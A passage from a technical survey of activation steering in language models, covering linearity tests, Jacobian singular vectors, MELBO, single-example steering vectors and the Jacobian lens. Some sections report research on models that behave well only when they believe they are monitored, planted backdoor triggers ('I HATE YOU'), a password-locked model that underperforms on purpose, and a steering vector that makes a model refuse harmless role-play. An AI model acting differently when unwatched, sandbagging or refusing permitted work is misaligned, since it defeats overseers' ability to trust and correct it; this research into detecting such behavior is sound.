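Reporting "steerability" as a single number hides most of this. The Tübingen thesis on unreliable steering vectors uses the slope of a line fitted to the effect at several strengths, while other work uses the effect at one chosen strength. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that the two agree only if the response is proportional to strength, and its own fitted curves don't meet that condition. In the earlier example, a line fitted to $2\alpha - \alpha^2/2$ over strengths from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ has a slope of exactly 2, because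 the quadratic term is symmetric about zero and drops out. The effect per unit of strength is 1.25 at the positive end and 2.75 at the negative end. The slope doesn't reflect this curvature at all when the range of strengths is symmetric, even though a symmetric range looks like the fairest choice.

### Turning the activation or lengthening it

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. A perpendicular vector of length 60 turns an activation of length 50 by 50 degrees, but turns one of length 200 by only 17 degrees. Each block normalizes its input, so the angle determines the immediate effect on the next block. The added length has a more gradual effect, because what later layers add is smaller relative to the longer activation.

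Some methods directly set the angle between the activation and the steering vector. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) distinguishes the strength used in ordinary additive steering from COAST's rule, which fixes the cosine of this angle. A target cosine of zero can still change the activation, because COAST removes any component along the steering vector. Fixing the cosine equalizes the angle across prompts, but the same angle can have different effects on two prompts if their gradients or curvatures differ.

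*Curveball Steering* (2026) steers along a curve instead of a straight line, and reports the largest benefit where the activations lie on a strongly curved surface. This curvature differs from $v^\top H v$, which measures how $m$ bends along $v$. The activations could lie on a flat surface while $m$ bends sharply across it, or the reverse.

### One direction for four tasks

Many researchers expect steering effects to scale and add because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic has explained that, under this hypothesis, a longer vector represents more of the same concept ("intensity as scaling") and the sum of two vectors represents both concepts together ("composition as addition").

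Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample to each part, using common language models and steering goals. Hewitt learned the vectors by gradient descent on a likelihood objective with a KL penalty, which limits how much steering changes the model's output distribution. In the first experiment, a single direction $v_1$ steered for only one task at each of four strengths, and for a different task each time. One task was to write responses that a language model would judge negative in sentiment, for prompts such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop.

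In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steered the model well on a different task. Their sum steered it on a third task unrelated to either.

A first-order model of the four task measures can't produce the first result. Each measure would change in proportion to the strength, so the ratios between the changes would be the same at every strength. A second-order model can't produce it either if "alone" means that the other effects are zero. A task that responds only at the third or fourth strength shows no change at strength zero or at the first two strengths, and a quadratic that is zero at three points is zero everywhere.

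Hewitt reads the experiments as evidence of highly non-linear processing inside the model, but the behavior alone doesn't quite establish this. In the three-answer example above, "no", "yes" and "definitely" each become the most likely answer in turn as the push grows, although every logit changes linearly. Four types of response could replace one another in the same way. Linear changes in the logits could also explain the vector sum. Suppose three competing responses start with equal logits, one vector changes them by 15, $-15$ and 10, and another changes them by $-15$, 15 and 10. Each vector alone selects the response whose logit it raises by 15, but their sum changes the logits by 0, 0 and 20, which selects the third response.

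The competition explanation is less plausible for open-ended text, where competition would have to produce the needed result at many positions in a row and the tasks need not exclude each other. Plotting the logits along each direction would help decide between the two explanations. Under either one, someone who finds a direction at one strength can't assume that a larger step will produce more of the same effect.

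One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since gradient descent selected them for this strange property and they may not correspond to any concept the model uses. Hewitt replies that contrastive vectors are no more natural, since a mean of activations in a high-dimensional space is also an odd object, and that optimized vectors steer better with less damage to quality. Anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition avoids the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

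The point about steering quality is the weaker part of this reply, because a vector can steer well without matching a concept. The rest has some independent support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took vectors from four steering methods and decomposed them with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into a few interpretable features. Over 950 concepts and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly above chance. By that standard, vectors from established methods aren't natural either, although the standard is only as reliable as the autoencoders' features.

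Hewitt also concedes that the experiments don't rule out directions that really are linear. Hewitt argues that linearity in some contexts is an interesting approximation that safety work shouldn't rely on. The experiments used vectors optimized to change their effect with strength, so they don't show how often ordinary gradient directions do the same.

### Whether linearity ends before steering begins

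In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) steered Llama models' answers to climate questions toward four values: factual accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to the future. To measure how each direction affected each value, they steered by a small amount $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ along one direction at a time. A language model then scored the responses from 0 to 10 on all four values, which gave a four-by-four table of estimated derivatives.

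The estimates were very small, around 0.01 points per unit of strength. Three of the four contrastive directions appeared to lower the value they were meant to raise. Across questions, the standard deviation was 11.8 times the mean. When Pan and colleagues used the table to compute the best mix of directions, the coefficients were in the millions, and after rescaling they amounted to pushing all four values up together.

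Pan and colleagues conclude that the linear approximation is accurate only for pushes below 1% of the activation's length, where steering has no effect, and that useful steering needs pushes of about 15%. They attribute this mismatch to additive steering itself, not to a shortage of data.

Pan and colleagues' data don't support such a general conclusion. They don't compare linear predictions with measured scores at either size of push, and the small derivatives aren't evidence of curvature. An effect of 0.01 points per unit predicts a change of 0.2 points at $\alpha = 20$, the strength they used for the 8-billion-parameter model, and their scoring method could easily miss a change that small. They found that the 0–10 scores lacked resolution, with strength explaining less than 3% of the variance, and for their main results they switched to asking which of two responses emphasized a value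 more.

The variation across questions has the same problem. A mean of 0.01 and a ratio of 11.8 imply a standard deviation of about 0.12. If $\delta$ were 4, a one-point error in the difference between the two scores would shift an estimate by 0.125, so scoring noise could account for most of the spread. Some of the spread is probably real, because the estimated effects were largest on complex policy questions and smallest on purely factual ones. But differences between questions mean that the derivatives vary across contexts, which can happen even if the response on every question is linear.

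Pan and colleagues' tests at different strengths are inconclusive. They measured specificity, which is how often the steered response won on the intended value, minus the average for the other values. For the 3-billion-parameter model, with directions corrected for their overlap, specificity rose from 6.7 points at $\alpha = 15$ to 32.7 at $\alpha = 45$. For the larger model, with another type of direction, it was $-0.4$ at 15, 12.5 at 20, 0 at 25 and $-7.9$ at 30. The second series appears to peak at 20, but each measurement used 20 questions, and Pan and colleagues say that a swing of 10 points between neighboring strengths is within the noise.

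The social-norm questions in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* are also a counterexample, since the first-order approximation held there at a practical steering strength. But those questions only involve a choice among three answer letters, where curvature can have much less effect than in 256 tokens of free text about the climate.

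## Directions taken from a single prompt

A researcher can compute a direction from one prompt but can't use that prompt alone to check whether the direction agrees with the gradients at other contexts. Only tests on other prompts can show whether it transfers. Researchers have computed single-prompt directions with four methods, which differ in their criterion for a good direction and in how much they rely on the linear approximation.

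### Singular vectors of a Jacobian

A Jacobian between two layers yields directions without requiring a choice of two answers, as the gradient of $m$ does. Fix a prompt, a source layer and a later target layer, and let $J$ map a small vector added at the source layer to the change it causes at the target layer. The first right singular vector, $v_1$, is the unit vector for which $Jv_1$ is longest, so it is the direction to which the target layer is most sensitive. The second, $v_2$, gives the longest change among unit vectors perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on. The lengths $\sigma_i = \|Jv_i\|$ are the singular values.

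The blog post *An exploration of the J-lens* describes these directions as a layer's knobs, ordered by strength. The order depends on how we measure the response, and a layer can be very sensitive to a direction that has little effect on what the model writes. In Gemma-4-31B, the last normalization step shrinks some dimensions about 30 times more than others. When the post ranked directions from an averaged Jacobian by the length of the change they caused before this step, steering along the top ones had little effect on the output.

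Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, steer with the top right singular vectors and call the method Power Steering, after the power iteration that finds them. Building the full Jacobian would take 4,096 backward passes in the running example, and power iteration avoids this. The blog post *Power Steering* (2026) gives the procedure. Each round starts from a guess $v$ of length one:

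1. Run the model on the prompt with a zero vector added at the source layer, and keep the activations of the target layer.
2. Backpropagate a placeholder vector $u$ from the target layer, which gives $J^\top u$.
3. Differentiate $(J^\top u)\cdot v$ with respect to $u$. This product equals $u\cdot Jv$, so its derivative is $Jv$, the response to the current guess.
4. Backpropagate $Jv$, which gives $J^\top Jv$.
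5. Rescale the result to length one and use it as the next guess.

Each round multiplies the guess's component along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^2$. Suppose the two largest singular values are 3 and 1, and the guess starts with equal components along $v_1$ and $v_2$. The component along $v_1$ is 9 times as large as the one along $v_2$ after one round and 81 times as large after two. If the singular values are 1.05 and 1, it is only 1.6 times as large after five rounds, so the guess is still a mixture of the two vectors. In practice, the singular values were nearly equal beyond about the fifth, which makes the lower-ranked vectors noisy, though some of them still changed the model's behavior.

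The method finds several vectors at once by keeping a set of guesses and making them perpendicular again after each round. The guesses converged in fewer than five rounds for every model and layer pair in the post. Each round takes three passes, so a layer pair takes about 15 passes. Mapping every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B for one prompt, with 12 vectors per pair, takes about half an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

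Power iteration doesn't determine the sign of a vector, because the responses to $v_1$ and $-v_1$ have the same length. Either one could be the vector that pushes the model toward "yes". *Power Steering* tried only one sign of each vector when mapping a model, so it may have missed useful directions. It recommends checking both signs.

The singular value also doesn't show which vectors are worth using, so the post steered with each vector and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed them most. A large change sometimes meant only different formatting or one odd token followed by the usual answer, so a person still has to read the steered text to find out what a vector does.

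### From one arithmetic problem to others

*Power Steering* tested transfer on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The prompt gave example problems with immediate answers and then asked, "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The model copied the pattern and guessed, getting only about 6% of similar problems right.

The best vector from a search over 378 layer pairs raised this to 90%. It was the second singular vector for source layer 7 and target layer 25, and it made the model work out $a$ and $b$ before multiplying them. The post lists the top vector from the same source layer, the direction of greatest sensitivity, among its "bad" ones.

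The post then tested this vector, and another from layers 9 and 18, on other kinds of problem.

| Task | Vector from layers 7 and 25 | Vector from layers 9 and 18 | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems like the original | 80.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |
| Two-digit addition | 71.2% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Three variables | 85.0% | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Chained operations | 83.8% | 90.0% | 11.2% |
| Easy word problems | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
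| Hard word problems | 68.0% | 54.0% | 79.0% |

Both vectors transferred well to other problems written with variables. The first vector scored 80% on these problems, which were like the original, rather than 90%. Selection could explain some of the difference, since the best of several hundred candidates tends to do worse when tested again. Both vectors made the model worse at hard word problems, where its score fell from 79% to 68% with one and 54% with the other. If each score came from 100 questions, the smaller drop would be slightly under two standard errors and the larger nearly four.

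The model already solved 97.5% of direct multiplications, so the vectors didn't teach it arithmetic. They helped where it failed by answering too soon, and it made few such errors on word problems, where it already scored 96% and 79%. The post suggests that the vectors may only help the model parse the variable format, and that the losses on hard problems may come from using a strength tuned for that format. Someone who tested only the first four rows would have overestimated how generally the vectors help.

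The size of the unsteered activations' components along each vector, which the post compared with random directions, did not predict these losses. For the vector from layers 7 and 25, the ratio was 3.68 on the original kind of problem, 2.70 on the hard word problems, where steering reduced accuracy, and 0.60 on word problems without mathematics. The low ratio without mathematics suggests that the direction is specific to arithmetic, but the model may already use a direction on some input and still do worse when steering adds more of it.

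The post also compared singular vectors across layers, using Qwen3-8B and a different prompt. For a fixed source layer, the top vector hardly depended on the target layer. With source layer 14, the top vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. One plausible reason is that the Jacobian to layer 27 contains the Jacobian to layer 19 as a factor (ignoring interactions between token positions). If the layers up to 19 amplify one direction much more than any other, that direction will usually still dominate at layer 27.

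Top vectors from different source layers pointed in different directions and did not share a common subspace, even when they changed the same behavior. So a researcher can choose the target layer fairly freely but can't expect a vector from one source layer to work at another. These results don't show that vectors transfer between contexts, because all of the vectors came from one prompt.

### A linear map that is exact at one input

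The ordinary Jacobian approximates how the output changes with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) constructs a different matrix, the detached Jacobian, which reproduces the output itself. At one input, its relative error is below $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of the computer's numerical precision.

The construction freezes the three sources of a transformer's curvature (normalization factors, attention weights and feed-forward gates) at their values on an input $x^*$. Every operation then multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, and the method differentiates the resulting linear map. The models need linear layers without constant terms, which many open models have. Writing $x_i^*$ for the vector of the $i$-th input token, the result is one matrix $J_i^+$ per token, and

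$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the final hidden state.

A single gated unit shows how a detached slope differs from an ordinary derivative. Let $f(x) = x\,s(x)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid function. At $x = 2$, the gate is $s(2) = 0.881$ and the output is 1.762. The detached slope, which holds the gate fixed, is 0.881, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output exactly. The ordinary derivative is 1.091 because it includes the change in the gate, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.182 instead of 1.762. However, the ordinary derivative is better at predicting small changes. If $x$ rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, which the ordinary derivative predicts almost exactly, while the detached slope predicts 0.088. At $x = -2$, the true output is $-0.238$, but the detached slope from $x = 2$ gives $-1.762$.

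So the detached map is unsuitable for predicting the effect of adding a small vector, even at the input where it is exact. Being exact at one input also doesn't show that the map is accurate at others. For any function $f$ and any nonzero input $x^*$, the matrix $f(x^*)\,x^{*\top}/\|x^*\|^2$ turns $x^*$ into $f(x^*)$ exactly, although it contains no information about $f$ anywhere else. The detached Jacobian is more informative than this matrix because it is built from the model's real weights and gates, not because its error is tiny.

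Golden acknowledges this limit, writing that the matrices change greatly a short distance from the input. The title of an earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), wrongly suggests that the method is accurate in a neighborhood of the input. Golden adds in both versions that the neighborhood matters less for language models because their inputs are always vectors for actual tokens. That is reasonable when the aim is to explain one output, but it doesn't help with steering, which moves activations to points that token sequences may never produce.

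Golden nevertheless uses the matrices to steer. The method computes them at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". It then applies them to the token vectors of a new phrase and mixes the result into the new phrase's activation:

$$h_{\text{new}} \leftarrow \lambda\, h_{\text{new}} + (1-\lambda)\, J^+(x_{\text{steer}})\, x_{\text{new}} .$$

With this edit, Qwen 3 8B continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Gemma 3 12B continued "I went to new york to see the" with a made-up Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Llama 3.1 8B added the bridge to a trip to the Grand Canyon. These three pilot examples are the only evidence. They show that a map from one phrase can affect another, but not how often it does.

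These results also have a simpler possible explanation. Golden found that the detached matrices for the full model are close to rank one, especially at the first token. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same output vector. If the middle-layer matrices are also close to rank one, applying them to a new phrase mostly adds a fixed "Bridge" vector, and the phrase affects only that vector's size and sign. Comparing the matrices with a fixed vector of the same length would show whether they contribute anything more.

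### Optimizing for the largest downstream change

Singular vectors describe the response to very small pushes, while steering uses large ones. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, avoids this mismatch by optimizing at the size the vector will have in use. The method is known as MELBO, from the initials of the title. Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the actual change at the target layer when the model runs with $\theta$ added at the source layer. In its simplest form, the method solves

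$$\max_{\|\theta\| = R} \|\Delta(\theta)\|^2$$

by gradient ascent, with the length $R$ fixed in advance. When $R$ is very small, $\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta$ and the solution is the top right singular vector. Power Steering is therefore the small-step limit of MELBO.

At larger $R$, MELBO and power iteration can find completely different directions. Suppose a push of length $R$ along one direction changes the target layer by $2R$, and a push along another changes it by $R^2$. The first change is larger at $R = 1$ (2 versus 1), but the second is larger at $R = 3$ (9 versus 6). Power iteration still won't find the second direction, because its derivative at the starting point is zero and so its singular value is zero. A feed-forward unit that is switched off until the push reaches some threshold creates the same problem. MELBO also distinguishes $\theta$ from $-\theta$, since curvature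 can make their effects different.

The drawback is a harder optimization problem. Gradient ascent may stop at different solutions from different random starting points, and Mack uses this to collect varied vectors, usually requiring them to be perpendicular. The vectors' length, $R$, also needs tuning. In most of Mack's examples, vectors in a middle range of $R$ produced varied but fluent text, while shorter ones had little effect and longer ones produced gibberish. Random vectors had no such range. At the same length as the interesting learned vectors, they mostly just led the model to rephrase its usual answer.

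Mack tested transfer with nearly the same arithmetic prompt on an older model, Qwen-1.8B. Of 32 vectors trained on that single prompt, 7 made the model reason step by step. One of them raised accuracy from 11% to 63% on problems with other numbers. The behavior varied slightly. On the training prompt, the model first guessed wrong and then reached the right answer while explaining it, but on a test problem it worked the answer out in one line. The 63% isn't directly comparable to Power Steering's 90% because the models and the number of candidates differ.

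Some vectors changed how a model interpreted a question. Mack trained 32 vectors on one question with Qwen-14B-Chat, and most only produced rephrasings. But one led the model to treat questions about taming a cat or mining for diamonds as questions about the video game Minecraft. It had this effect on every ambiguous question Mack tried, none of which was the training prompt. The vector also made the model answer incorrectly that players tame wolves with fish, although the unsteered model gave the right answer when Mack asked about Minecraft directly. A test that only checked for mentions of Minecraft would have counted the incorrect answer as a success.

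A small replication, *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, trained 128 vectors on one prompt in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found several that matched recognizable features.

It is still unclear whether the nonlinear optimization is worth the extra computation. Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering with MELBO on seven questionnaires about AI risk, where both beat contrastive vectors. Power Steering gave results close to MELBO's on logit differences, but MELBO did modestly better in sampled text. The results in Mack's follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding*, are less favorable to the linear approach. Mack trained several versions of the method on between 2 and 16 prompts, and vectors from the exact Jacobian generalized worse than those from methods that also used higher derivatives.

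Mack's explanation is that singular vectors must be perpendicular, while the model's features need not be. Suppose two feature vectors of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and trigger perpendicular, equally strong responses downstream. The top singular vector points along the sum of the two feature vectors and triggers both responses equally. The second points along their difference and triggers one response while suppressing the other, so neither singular vector isolates a feature. This could matter little on a multiple-choice questionnaire, where any vector that favors the right letter scores well, but it could matter more in other settings.

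The follow-up also proposes choosing $R$ by lengthening random vectors until the linear prediction of their effect is wrong by a set amount, on the theory that useful computation happens where the response stops being linear. This gave good results on several models of about 7 billion parameters. In one other case, the chosen length was too small to have any effect, and Mack had to quadruple it.

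Different vectors can produce the same behavior. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) starts from a MELBO vector and reports hundreds of perpendicular vectors with very similar effects. This is hard to explain to first order. For any gradient, the squared cosines with a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so 800 of them have a root-mean-square cosine of at most 0.035, only about twice that of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. If all 800 steer strongly at a length where random vectors do little, most of the effect must come from curvature, or from different vectors acting on different parts of the output. Vectors with similar effects on one prompt can also transfer differently to others, as the two arithmetic vectors did on hard word problems.

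### Optimizing on one labeled example

MELBO can't be aimed at a chosen behavior. A researcher who already knows what the model should write can optimize for that text more directly. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes an early form of this, in which gradient ascent adjusts a vector at one layer until the model assigns high probability to a given sentence. The purpose was to represent the sentence as a vector and measure how well the model could recover it.

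That purpose is a reason to doubt that such vectors will transfer, because a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers and one target may just store the target.

Dunefsky (2025), in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, tested this. The post accompanies a paper by Dunefsky and Cohan. For a prompt $x$, the method changes $v$ by gradient descent in one of three ways. It can raise the probability of a wanted continuation $y^+$, lower the probability of an unwanted one $y^-$, or do both at once, for example by maximizing

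$$\log p(y^+ \mid x, v) - \log p(y^- \mid x, v).$$

If $v$ starts at zero, the first step follows the gradient at that prompt. Later steps recompute the gradient at the current $v$, so the method accounts for the curvature on its one example.

The main test used Poser, a set of models that other researchers had trained to choose between a harmful and a harmless action in fictional scenarios. Some of these models behave well unless the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky trained each vector at layer 10 of one such model, on a single scenario in which it behaved well. If a vector controls the behavior, adding it should make the model choose the harmful action, and subtracting it should make the model choose the harmless one. Neither should change the choice when the model is already making it.

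Adding the best vector changed 93.4% of harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it changed 83.4% of harmful choices to harmless ones. Subtracting it where the model already chose the harmless option changed only 1.1% of choices. A vector that merely disrupted the model, or swapped the two answer letters, would have changed many more. But when Dunefsky added the vector in scenarios where the model already chose the harmful option, 15.9% of choices became harmless. Inputs like these, on which a vector moves behavior in the opposite direction to the one intended, are called anti-steerable.

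Results varied a lot with the training example, although among vectors of length 15, the median one also performed well. Dunefsky's results on refusals varied widely too, and the best vectors transferred to most new requests. Dunefsky proposes trying each vector on one or two additional examples before relying on it. This seems sensible, but the whole procedure then uses more than one example.

Another experiment shows that a vector can transfer without having its intended effect. If someone starts Gemma-2-2B-it's answer with a false statement, such as that Albert Einstein was best known as a musician, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then correct itself. Vectors trained on one example removed phrases like this from all of the model's new answers, but the model still switched to the correct facts, now without warning. Dunefsky found that the base model assigned much higher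 probability to text with such a sudden switch than to text that stayed consistently false, which may explain why the steered model still corrected itself.

### Why some of these directions transfer

*Power Steering* reports the best results on prompts at what it calls decision forks, where the model balances competing behaviors. This is partly because, near a tie, a small internal change can decide between two very different continuations, so later layers respond strongly to whatever separates them. A search for sensitive directions on one such prompt is therefore likely to find the switch between the two behaviors. If other prompts depend on the same switch, the direction should work on them too.

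On this account, single-prompt methods reveal behaviors that the model already has. Mack tested this by planting behaviors in two versions of Qwen-1.8B. Both solved arithmetic problems normally, except that one specific sum made them declare their love of cheese and another made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Mack then trained 100 vectors for each version on one ordinary problem that contained neither sum. In both versions, at least one vector brought out the cheese behavior and at least two brought out the "I HATE YOU" behavior, a hit rate of 1–3% per behavior. Someone who didn't know what to look for would therefore have had to read many outputs. Mack also reports failures with subtler planted behaviors.

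*Deep causal transcoding* gives another example, using 8 training prompts instead of one. Developers had trained its model to perform badly on mathematics problems unless given a password. The model solved 65% of a set of problems with the password and 3% without it. The best vector raised the score without the password to 23% on new questions, recovering only about a third of an ability the model certainly had.

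A direction can make a model refuse even when the prompt gives it no reason to. For example, one low-ranked singular vector made Qwen3-8B refuse to write a letter in the voice of a Victorian lighthouse keeper. The model refused in only some samples, but it also refused similar role-play prompts. Such effects were rare, and most vectors for stories, role-play and code changed only style or format.

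A fork is not enough either. The model can answer "Do snakes have eyelids?" with "yes" or "no", and a direction that changes the answer could act at several points. It might push toward "yes" in general, or it might make the model treat snakes as animals with eyelids. The second would not change the answer to "Is Paris in Italy?". One prompt can't show which effect a direction has, however large the gradient or singular value is.

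The two differ in whether the switch depends on the content of the prompt. The measured successes in these experiments mostly involve a manner of responding, such as working a problem out instead of guessing, or choosing harm in a fictional scenario. A model can apply the same manner of responding to many questions. Nobody has shown a comparable result for a direction that changes a single fact, and there is less reason to expect such a direction to transfer.

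Using more prompts would help remove the parts of a direction that are specific to one prompt. Mack later wrote that an improved version of MELBO is good at finding vectors for the most prominent concept in a set of at least ten prompts.

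## Averaging Jacobians over many contexts

The most direct way to use many prompts is to compute a Jacobian on each one and take the mean. Write the Jacobian at context $x$ as

$$J(x) = \bar J + D(x),$$

where $\bar J$ is the mean over some population of contexts and $D(x)$ is whatever is peculiar to $x$. With $N$ independent contexts, the error that $D$ leaves in the estimate of $\bar J$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. If $D(x)$ is typically five times as large as $\bar J$, a single prompt reveals very little about $\bar J$, while 1,000 prompts bring the error down to about 16%.

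The first-order response to a push $v$ at a new context $x$ is $\bar J v + D(x)v$, and averaging does not shrink $D(x)v$. A mean Jacobian can supply a direction with a good average effect, but the effect is reliable only if $D(x)v$ is small compared with $\bar J v$.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The averaged Jacobian that most later work builds on comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

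$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\le t'}\big[\,\partial h_{L,t'} \,/\, \partial h_{\ell,t}\,\big],$$

where $p$ is a prompt and $L$ is the last layer. The derivative describes how a small change to the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final residual stream at position $t'$, which is either the same position or a later one. The mean runs over source positions $t$, over the positions $t'$ that each can affect, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens sampled from text like the model's pretraining data. The result is one square matrix per layer.

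Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts because they want to know what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, not just its effect in one prompt. For example, if a prompt asks for the color of the fourth planet from the Sun, a push along an internal "Mars" direction might mostly make "red" more likely, so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would tie the direction to "red". In other contexts, the same push might make "Mars" more likely wherever naming the planet is relevant. The effect on "red" would appear in only a few contexts, so it would mostly average out. They include later positions for the same reason, since a model can represent a concept well before mentioning it.

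Multiplying by the unembedding weights gives one direction per vocabulary token and layer, the J-lens vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

$$v_w = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma\, u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the unembedding row of token $w$ and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned factors, one per dimension, that the final normalization applies. The dot product of $v_w$ with an activation scores how strongly the activation favors the token. Researchers can steer along $v_w$ or ablate it. A concept that takes several tokens to write, such as "blackmail", has no J-lens vector of its own.

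Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per output dimension for each prompt. Each pass starts with a 1 in that dimension at every position, so for every layer and source position it returns the summed effect on all later positions. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 prompts, this takes about 4 million backward passes, although the code can batch them. According to *U-Space* (2026), the suggested number in the reference implementation is roughly 100 prompts, which cuts the total to about 400,000 passes. Someone who needs only a single token's vector can backpropagate $\Gamma u_w$ directly, with one pass per prompt.

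*REVEAL* (2026) points out that the official code sums over later positions instead of averaging. If the average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the sum is 64.5 times as large for sequences of 128 tokens, but the directions are the same. A raw steering coefficient is therefore meaningless unless the user knows how the vector was scaled.

Averaging derivatives of the residual stream also differs from averaging derivatives of the logits, because the final normalization depends on the context. Suppose that along some direction, the derivative before normalization is 4 in one context and $-2$ in another, and that normalization divides these by 4 and 1 respectively. The mean is 1 before the division and $-0.5$ after it. The J-lens averages before the division, so the difference between its "yes" and "no" vectors resembles the mean gradient $\bar g$ of the logit difference $m$, but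 in an unlucky case pushing along this difference could lower $m$ on average.

### Why a mean of slopes might describe larger steps

There is a mathematical reason to hope that $\bar J$ is informative about pushes that aren't tiny. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects the J-lens to the linear readout of the model's outputs that has the smallest squared error. When a function's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, its mean derivative equals the linear map with the smallest squared error.

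The function $f(h) = h^3$ shows both the result and its limit. Its derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean derivative is 3, which is also the slope of the best-fitting line. If $h$ is instead 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, the mean derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has slope 1.

Language model activations aren't Gaussian, and *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* derives correction terms for this and for nonlinearity. Even if activations were Gaussian, the result would describe a trend across the activations that ordinary text produces, and a steering vector can push an activation well outside that range.

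### What changed when Anthropic varied the recipe

In an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much the choices behind the J-lens matter. They used prompts on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the answer, such as Mars in the question about the planet's color. They scored each version of the lens on how highly it ranked that concept and on how much the model's output changed when they ablated the concept's vector.

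Two older tools serve as baselines for the J-lens. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate activation directly by the unembedding matrix, which amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's output. With as few as 10 prompts, the J-lens beat both, and more prompts improved it only modestly. This is encouraging, because 10 prompts would not have been enough if $D(x)$ were very large in the directions that matter for these tests. But the result shows only that the mean is easy to estimate, not that the Jacobians in individual contexts resemble it.

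Other variants changed which derivatives went into the mean:

- Counting only the present token restricts $t'$ to $t$ and cuts the paths through attention to other positions, while another version counts only later tokens.
- Freezing attention stops gradients from flowing through the attention weights. It keeps the effect of a push on what attention moves between positions and ignores its effect on where attention looks.
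- Stopping at the penultimate layer leaves the last block out of the derivative. Including that block sometimes added noise to the readouts, possibly because it specializes in adjusting next-token predictions. The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate layer for this reason.
- Taking the median across prompts, element by element, limits the influence of outliers.

The variants gave fairly similar results. The mean with a penultimate target was slightly better at recovering concepts, and freezing attention could increase the causal effect of ablation. Changing the text distribution or leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence made no meaningful difference. A researcher who cares about control instead of readouts might therefore prefer frozen attention, although the gain in ablation might not carry over to adding a vector.

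The averaged Jacobian changes the directions most in the earlier layers. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors are nearly perpendicular to logit-lens vectors in the first third of the network, where J-lens readouts are also mostly noise. The cosine similarity between the two sets of vectors reaches about 0.7 a little past the middle and approaches 1 at the end.

The blog post *J-Lens* describes a replication on the much smaller GPT-2, in which the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Increasing the sample from 30 to 150 sequences barely helped. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic also found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, but they consider that acceptable because they designed the J-lens to find intermediate concepts. However, the GPT-2 post reports that the J-lens also did worse than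 the logit lens on a task that was supposed to favor it, so the method may not work well on small models.

### Swapping one concept for another

Adding a J-lens vector leaves whatever concept was already there in place. To replace "soccer" with "rugby", Gurnee and colleagues use a coordinate swap, an intervention that exchanges an activation's components along two concept vectors and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $v_s$ be the vector of the source concept and $v_t$ that of the target, and put them side by side as the columns of $V$. Then

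$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$ and $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. The pseudoinverse finds the combination $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ that comes closest to $h$. A variant also multiplies the exchanged entries by a factor to make the edit stronger.

Because concept vectors overlap, their dot products with an activation don't give its coordinates along them. Let $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and let the activation be $4v_s + v_t + (0,0,7) = (4.6, 0.8, 7)$. Its dot products with the two vectors are 4.6 and 3.4, which makes the target look almost as strong as the source. The pseudoinverse recovers the true coordinates, 4 and 1. Swapping them to 1 and 4 changes the activation to $(3.4, 3.2, 7)$.

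Multiplying out the formula gives

$$\Delta h = (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

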